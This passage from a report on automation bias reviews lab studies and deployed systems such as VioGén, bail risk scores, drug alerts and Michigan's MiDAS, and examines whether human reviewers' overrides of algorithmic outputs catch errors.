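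These figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added 20 points and wrong ones would have taken away 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, right suggestions would have added 40 points and wrong ones would have taken away 20.

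Software can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye measurements showed they also spent less time looking at those cases. This suggests the omission errors began with where readers looked, before they made any judgement.

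*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They gave their own estimate first, then saw the AI's. The study classed each estimate by whether it fell above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of these cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38/560). The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the errors larger.

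### Advice from language models

A language model, unlike a cockpit warning, can justify a wrong answer in fluent prose. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how such answers affect doctors in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases. Both groups could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

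Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, including three in which both groups got sound advice. If the two groups scored equally on those three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

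NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. This was optional, so they weren't just following the experiment's rules. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference between the groups comes from correct advice helping one of them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below it.

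*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an AI assistant that gives bad advice. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

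With this feedback, people adopted a helpful assistant's answers 67% of the time and an unhelpful one's 21% of the time. Without it, they adopted the helpful assistant's answers 38% of the time and the unhelpful one's 48%, having learned nothing about the unhelpful assistant's reliability from five conversations in which it was always wrong.

Feedback also had limits. The first experiment ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong on the previous four questions, with a correction after each, still persuaded 61% of people.

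Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants in that experiment got only 49% of the questions right by themselves, which is about chance, so they had little evidence to weigh against the assistant's. The stronger finding is about learning, and it is relevant to a benefits clerk who never hears which refusals were wrong, because the clerk is in the same position as the participants without feedback.

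### Why people follow or miss errors

One cause is the trust people build up from a system's past accuracy. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately created a record of accuracy with their ten correct suggestions. But people may not need such a record to rely on a system. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance was high from the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

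The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work, and people with a favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer.

People may also feel that the computer shares responsibility for the task. In the student flight experiment, those who said the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong prompts, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered the questionnaire after flying, so some may have been trying to make sense of what they had already done.

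Rare errors are harder to catch even without automation. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner.

If reviewers of AI decisions behaved in the same way, better software would make them worse at catching its errors:

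| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors the reviewer misses | Escaped errors per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

The middle and right-hand columns move in opposite directions. Fewer errors escape as the software improves, so the office is still better off with good software. But it can't use the 93% catch rate from a trial with bad software to predict how many errors its clerks will catch with good software.

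### Losing the skill to intervene

Automation can also weaken a person's ability to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill and a current understanding of the process, and people get both from doing the work. Automation removes that practice, but the operator still has to take over in abnormal situations, which require more skill than usual.

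Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will lack that experience. A benefits office could have the same problem ten years after buying its software, when the clerks who once decided claims themselves have retired.

Evidence from aviation fits her argument. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate, although they believed they were still highly skilled. Without earlier scores for the same pilots, it is hard to know how much skill they had lost or whether automation was the cause. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports a study suggesting that heavy reliance on automation can also weaken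 the critical thinking pilots need in unexpected situations.

An ordinary experiment on automation bias could miss a loss of skill. Suppose clerks catch 80% of wrong refusals before their office adopts its software. Five years later, they catch 50% with or without it. The experiment would find no automation bias because the clerks do equally badly either way. To detect the loss, the office would have to compare them with their own earlier results or with clerks who still decide claims unaided.

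### Evidence against a general bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people follow a prediction more closely when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants, and found no extra deference to the algorithm in any of them.

In the experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it among the civil servants, and suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm to pursue parents who claimed childcare benefits.

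This is good evidence against the idea that people defer to computers more than to other people. It doesn't contradict the flight experiments, which compared wrong advice with no advice. A clerk who follows a wrong recommendation from a colleague as readily as one from software would show no automation bias by the Dutch test, but the claimant would still lose the money.

Algorithm aversion is also well documented. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm forecast became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A right to override may therefore make staff more willing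 to accept software, whether or not they catch its errors.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias may arise in different conditions. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion when they let people see the algorithm's mistakes. People who never learn which outputs were wrong have less reason to lose trust in the system.

Automation bias also varies with knowledge of AI, but it doesn't rise or fall steadily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Very few participants were experts, however. According to Kahn and colleagues, only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

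Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%. Cadets were also, sensibly, more willing to change their answers when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing".

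The cadets' military and AI training could explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

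They also report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The 702 civilians each completed five easy trials, and about 45% of those trials, or roughly 1,580, came with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. The paper counts people as following advice only if they switch, so someone who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would have counted as rejecting the advice.

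### What reduces the bias

Training that explains automation bias can help people follow fewer wrong prompts. In a second flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told another that they must verify every prompt, and taught a third about omission and commission errors. Out of six wrong prompts, the group with the usual instructions followed 3.84 on average and the group taught about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer. Telling students to verify made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt. None of the training reduced omission errors.

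Adding a second crew member didn't help either. This is a reason for concern at companies that require two people to approve a decision, but the students in each pair shared one screen, and the second also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The experiment didn't test two people judging a case separately, which is what the EU's AI Act requires for remote identification.

General AI training does not fully protect against automation bias. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had all completed 20 hours of such training and still showed the bias. They might have done even worse without the course, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

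The results on accountability conflict. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in recruitment, cites another flight experiment in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Making clerks answer for accuracy gives them a reason to check the payslips, which they would have reason to skip if they answered only for the number of claims they completed.

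Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for users of agents. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But it can also make people too slow to accept good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with an AI system based on GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026). Those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians without AI, who scored 75%.

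On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. The AI scored close to 90% alone, so clinicians who stuck to their own first answer were usually more likely to lower their score than raise it. The trial didn't deliberately include wrong advice, so it can't show how well deciding first would have protected clinicians from it.

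In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% when the AI did. The AI had apparently picked up the clinician's ideas, so its agreement was weak evidence that those ideas were right. A system that asks people to decide first should therefore produce its own answer before it receives theirs.

Warnings about particular answers may work better than general caution. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They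 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light will give false reassurance if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Explanations are less dependable. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing clinicians pictures of the basis for the AI's answer gave no significant protection. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a clerk can check the note "income taken from tax file 4471" by comparing the name on the file with the name on the claim, but has no such check for "high risk based on 43 factors".

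Quick feedback had the largest effect in these experiments. In Jones and colleagues' study, it cut reliance on the unhelpful assistant from 48% to 21%. Few offices learn the right answer to each case so quickly, but they can create some feedback by inserting cases with known errors among the real ones.

### How far laboratory results apply

Many participants in these experiments had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work.

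An experiment's task can prevent participants from using what they know. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a fictional AI system and fictional diseases and tissue samples so that earlier knowledge wouldn't affect the results. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the knowledge a real doctor would have, which is one of the main defences against a wrong suggestion.

Catching errors can also be harder in real work than in an experiment. A student in a simulator has one short session, while a clerk may review proposals every day for years and lose skill. Experimenters also plant many errors so that they have enough to count. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set of mammograms and in half of the cases that Qazi and colleagues gave to their treatment group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying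 the mammography figures directly to practice. A radiologist whose software erred once in 200 cases would have far fewer chances to learn to distrust it, and Wolfe's luggage experiment suggests that the radiologist would miss a larger share of its errors.

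## How often people override in practice

Few experiments reproduce the job of a radiologist whose software errs once in 200 cases. The best evidence about such jobs comes from systems in use, where people decide real cases for years and someone's safety or income depends on the result. But workplaces have no list of correct answers to check decisions against, so the usual evidence is the override rate, the proportion of reviewed outputs that people change or reject. Published rates range from about 5% to over 90%. Most come from tools that add up points or look up rules, which are much simpler than current AI models.

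### Scores that people rarely change

Police in Spain use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. An officer asks the woman questions and enters her answers, and the software assigns a risk level from no risk to extreme. The level determines her protection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police check discreetly from time to time on women with the lowest scores and give an alarm button to those with the highest.

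Officers can raise the risk level by hand if they see more danger than the score indicates. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of risk assessments, an override rate of 5%. Officials gave the same figure ten years later in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), so either officers' habits had barely changed or nobody had measured the rate again.

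Overriding takes an officer time, and they may have to defend their judgement. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found that officers raise the level even less often when they feel overworked, and that they may lack clear instructions on when to step in, according to a copy of its audit in the AI Incident Database. Spain's Interior Ministry told elDiario.es that the audit lacked rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, while police had made more than five million assessments since 2007. The objection is fair for conclusions drawn from the interviews, though the ministry had refused Eticas access to its data. It doesn't affect the 95% figure, which officials have also repeated.

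Whether the overrides helped is unknown. The New York Times reports that 14 of every 100 women whom VioGén rated low risk later reported more harm. If officers raised five of every 100 low scores, they could have given extra protection to at most five of those 14.

The newspaper also found that VioGén had given negligible or low scores to 55 of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Whether this shows that officers should have overridden far more often depends on how many women get such scores. If 90% of all the women assessed did, a woman with a negligible or low score would have been about one-seventh as likely to be killed as a woman with a higher one. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025.

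Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi, which scores each inmate on 43 risk factors. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge typically receives a report that includes its conclusions, and as of 2022 RisCanvi affected the cases of about 7,713 people, according to Euronews (2024). The professionals who make the decisions can disagree with the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases.

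Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence* treats this as acceptance by default. It cites a small study in which 42.7% of the prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend on temporary release. That percentage is not an error rate, because if a score means a 57% chance of reoffending, 43% of the people who get it won't reoffend even when every score is right.

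Staff may also agree with RisCanvi because relying on it is sensible. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. *El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study of VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice, but high agreement alone can't establish that.

Advisers in the Polish job centres had little time for overrides, and the rules also made overrides difficult. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that the software's three profiles covered 2%, 65% and 33% of the unemployed, and that the rules made it hard to change a person's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many people from job programmes and left them with no right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon,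 a digital rights group that examined statistics from 100 labour offices, called for such a right.

Low rates such as these may leave out some overrides. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes the computer-based interview from which the Polish software calculated its score. One question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 fixed answers. A clerk who expected the software to assign the wrong profile could have chosen a different answer instead of changing the result afterwards. A Spanish officer could do the same when entering a woman's replies. In both cases, the log would record agreement with the software, although the clerk or officer had decided the outcome.

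### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital software produces the opposite pattern. When a doctor orders a drug, the software warns if the patient is allergic to it or if it reacts badly with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Reviews since van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) have found that doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) examined the reasons, because rising override rates had caused concern about patient safety.

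In one hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The same paper lists early studies with override rates of 58% to 95% and recent ones with rates of 91% to 96%.

People override alerts mainly because there are so many. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs ordered. Many such alerts concern risks that the doctor already knows about or that don't matter for the patient. After seeing enough of them, people start dismissing alerts without reading them, which is called alert fatigue.

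Dismissing an alert usually takes little effort. The Saudi hospitals had a menu of reasons for overriding, but nobody recorded a reason in 37.7% of overrides. Some hospitals make overriding harder. Doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, for example, have to enter a password (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*). This may make a doctor pause, but it takes the same effort whether the alert is useless or important.

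Many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 interaction alerts in US primary care, from software that had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40%, a much higher share than in the hospitals above. Reviewers judged 496 of the overrides and found 68% appropriate. Most of the rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so a smaller share of their colleagues' overrides may have been inappropriate.

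It is also uncertain whether patients would be better off if doctors followed more alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, describes the alerts' effect on patients as unproven.

A high override rate is weak evidence that doctors are in control of the software, because they can override alerts without reading them. Suppose two doctors each get 1,000 alerts, 50 of which matter. The first reads them all, heeds those 50 and overrides the other 950. The second heeds 50 at random and overrides the rest unread. Both override 95% of their alerts, but the second heeds only two or three of the alerts that matter.

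The Spanish officers' 5% override rate and the Saudi doctors' 95% rate may have the same cause, which is that people usually make the choice that lets the work continue. With no extra effort, an officer accepts the score and a doctor keeps the original order, which counts as an override. Programmers also let the work continue when they approve nearly all of a coding agent's prompts.

### Judges who reject the default

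After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, along with a recommendation. Judges can reject the recommendation, and they often do.

Kentucky made such a score mandatory in 2011. The default was to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring them to put up money. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge did this for only 37% of them, overriding the default for about two-thirds. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for this group would have risen from 63% to 100%. Instead it rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below 63%. Some judges followed the default for more than 70% of these defendants and others for almost none.

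Stevenson and Doleac point to the judges' incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Overriding a recommendation to release is therefore safer for the judge. In Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges, the median judge gave only about 40% of low-risk offenders the lighter sentence that a similar tool recommended. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

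New Jersey introduced risk scores too, and its jail population fell sharply. Its governors appoint judges, and both governors in office around that time supported the reform. That fits the explanation about incentives, but New Jersey made other changes to its bail law at the same time, and those may also explain the drop.

Even a tool that judges usually overrule can influence them. Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed decisions even where the predicted risk stayed the same. If judges would have been lenient in 30 of 100 marginal cases without a recommendation, they would be lenient in about 40 when the tool recommended leniency. They would still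 override about 60% of the recommendations, but the tool would have changed the bail decisions for about ten people.

### Whether the judges' overrides were better

None of this shows whether the judges were right to disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) answered that question for a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so their decisions could be judged by a single standard.

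Judges may override the tool because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers, not because they predict misconduct better or worse. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

The second difficulty is that the judge had detained some of that 80%, so nobody knows what they would have done if free.

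The researchers got around this by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Here is how the method works, with invented numbers:

1. Judge A releases 80% of her defendants, and 12% of those she releases commit misconduct.
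2. The researchers take the 80% of all defendants with the lowest scores, whichever judge they had.
3. Within that group, one judge released 90%, of whom 10% committed misconduct. Another released 95%, of whom 10.5% did.
4. A straight line through these two points reaches 11% at a release rate of 100%. This is the estimate for what would have happened if the court had released the whole group.
5. Judge A's 12% is one point higher than the algorithm's 11%, so her departures from its ranking made the results worse.

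The researchers compared all 62 judges with the algorithm at many release rates. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen whom to release at random.

That last figure is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. The 90% estimate is more certain, with a standard error of about six points. It depends on extending the lines correctly, but many judges released almost everyone with a low score, so the lines didn't have to extend far. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse.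 Without the near-random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share from 0% to 98%.

The judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, and been better at predicting it, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct and weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the others weren't giving up accuracy for fairness.

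The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is the strongest evidence from any of these systems that human overrides can improve decisions. These judges overrode about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The evidence on why some judges did better is only suggestive.

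### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer a hotline for reports of abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each report for investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records on the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still decline to investigate, but needs a supervisor's approval.

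Some of the software's database queries then wrongly returned zero, so a parent's past involvement with the system could disappear from the calculation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with recalculated scores they should have seen. Its data covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived, excluding those where the screener had no choice.

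Staff screened in 66% of the reports that the software labelled mandatory and overrode the label on the other 34%. When the label was wrong, they overrode it 43% of the time. They noticed errors even more often when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Reports that should have been labelled mandatory were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

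The screeners didn't need to know that the software was faulty. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, information the software didn't have. They could also open the county's records, which still contained the family history missing from the calculation, and they knew how to read them because they had all done the job before the scores were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the software displayed only a number. If it had listed the facts behind the score, the screeners might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

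A benefits clerk whose screen shows only what the software fetched has none of these advantages, and may approve a refusal based on the wrong person's tax file. New screeners may lack the experience, as Bainbridge predicted would happen when new operators replaced those who had run a plant by hand.

The screeners also seem to have used their overrides well, recognising families who needed help. After a report is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to offer services. Among the reports scored 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15% of the others.

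This comparison is limited, however, because the fault did not affect families at random. Only families with records could have records missing, and they may differ from other families in ways that a screener would hear on the phone. A "wrong" score is also only one that differed from what the model should have calculated, and the correct score could itself have been a bad prediction. Staff still investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since most of the score errors were small.

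Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% before the software arrived to 71% afterwards. The screeners changed their decisions because of the score but kept using other information, as the designers of such systems usually hope they will.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency appears to offer a direct comparison between decisions made with and without a person. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system searched for claims where the worker's information didn't match the employer's. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency found over 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. People found to have committed fraud owed a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

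The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

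(The 93% that many reports quote, including Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier batch of automatic findings. The Guardian puts that batch at 22,427 cases.)

The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but human review may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to investigators. If it sent them the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer of those findings would have been wrong even if the investigators had approved them all without looking.

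The gap could also make review look less useful than it was. The agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out everyone an investigator cleared. Suppose the computer referred 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were false, the same proportion as among the automatic findings. If the investigators upheld all 150 true ones, they must have upheld about 118 false ones to produce a reversal rate of 44%. They would have cleared the other 732, or 86% of the people falsely accused. But the reversal rate would also be 44% if the investigators had upheld every accusation and 44% of the accusations were false.

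Some reversals reflect missing proof rather than a proven error. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals of findings that involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over three months and concluded that the person must have been working in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer could supply wages week by week.

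The wage-averaging cases also show a limit of human review, because an investigator who followed the agency's own method would have reached the same wrong result as the computer. Without those cases, the reversal rate among findings with staff involvement that had been reviewed by then would have been about 13%. There is no such breakdown for the automatic findings, so the two groups can't be compared on that basis.

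In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had contacted the claimant and learned something new. Since August 2015, staff have made every fraud decision, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information.

### What the cases have in common

The table lists the systems with a measured override rate. Only the study of bail in the mid-Atlantic city has causal evidence on whether overriding improved the results.

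| System | Unit | Override rate | Whether overriding helped | Evidence on that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Risk assessment | About 5% | Unknown | None |
| Drug alerts, two Saudi hospitals | Alert | 95% | Unclear | Experts' review of a small sample |
| Drug alerts, US primary care | Alert | 60% | 68% of sampled overrides were appropriate | Experts' review |
| Bail in Kentucky | Low- or moderate-risk defendant | About two-thirds, for the median judge | Unknown | None |
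| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Defendant | 18% | Made results worse for about 90% of judges | Causal |
| Allegheny hotline | Report labelled mandatory | 34%, or 43% if the label was wrong | Probably | Comparison |

The override rate is a poor guide to which overseers added value. Four features of the work seem to matter more, though the evidence for them varies.

To override well, people need information that the software doesn't have and the skill to use it. The Allegheny screeners had the phone call and the original records. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and most of them used the report's extra details badly. This comparison is between different jobs, though, and predicting whether a stranger will miss a court date may simply be harder than noticing that a family's record is missing.

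The personal risk of disagreeing with a recommendation has the best causal support as an influence on overrides. Albright's natural experiment separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, and the results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the likely cause is the election rather than a change in how dangerous the defendants were.

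Supervisors can also discourage overrides. A tool used in US immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, even though it now made many more of them, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. This before-and-after comparison is worrying for anyone who relies on overrides as a safeguard, because the people checking the tool's recommendations mostly accepted an abrupt change in them.

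Having many cases to handle appears to make people choose whichever option lets them move on. The evidence comes from the large number of hospital alerts and Eticas' finding about overworked police officers, but both are only comparisons. A hospital could test the effect properly by showing fewer alerts to a randomly chosen group of doctors and checking whether they heeded more of the important ones.

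Feedback has the least evidence from real offices of any of these features, although it had a large effect in the laboratory. Most of these overseers learn about only one kind of mistake. A judge may hear that a released defendant has committed another crime, but never learns that a jailed one would have stayed out of trouble. Such one-sided feedback can do harm. Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. Hotline screeners also get one-sided feedback, because a social worker visits the families they screen in, but the screeners may hear nothing more about the others unless somebody calls again.

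## How to test whether an override works

An office that never learns which of its accepted decisions were wrong can still count its overrides. But the total combines errors that reviewers caught with sound outputs that they changed by mistake. The override rate, O, is:

**O = e·h + (1 − e)·f**

The error rate, e, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The hit rate, h, is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. The override rate, O, isn't enough to work out e, h and f, because many combinations of them give the same O.

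Suppose two benefits offices each decide 10,000 claims with software, and clerks review every one.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the software | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors the clerks catch | 180 | 188 |
| Sound outputs the clerks wrongly override | 98 | 90 |
| Total overrides | 278 | 278 |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 812 |

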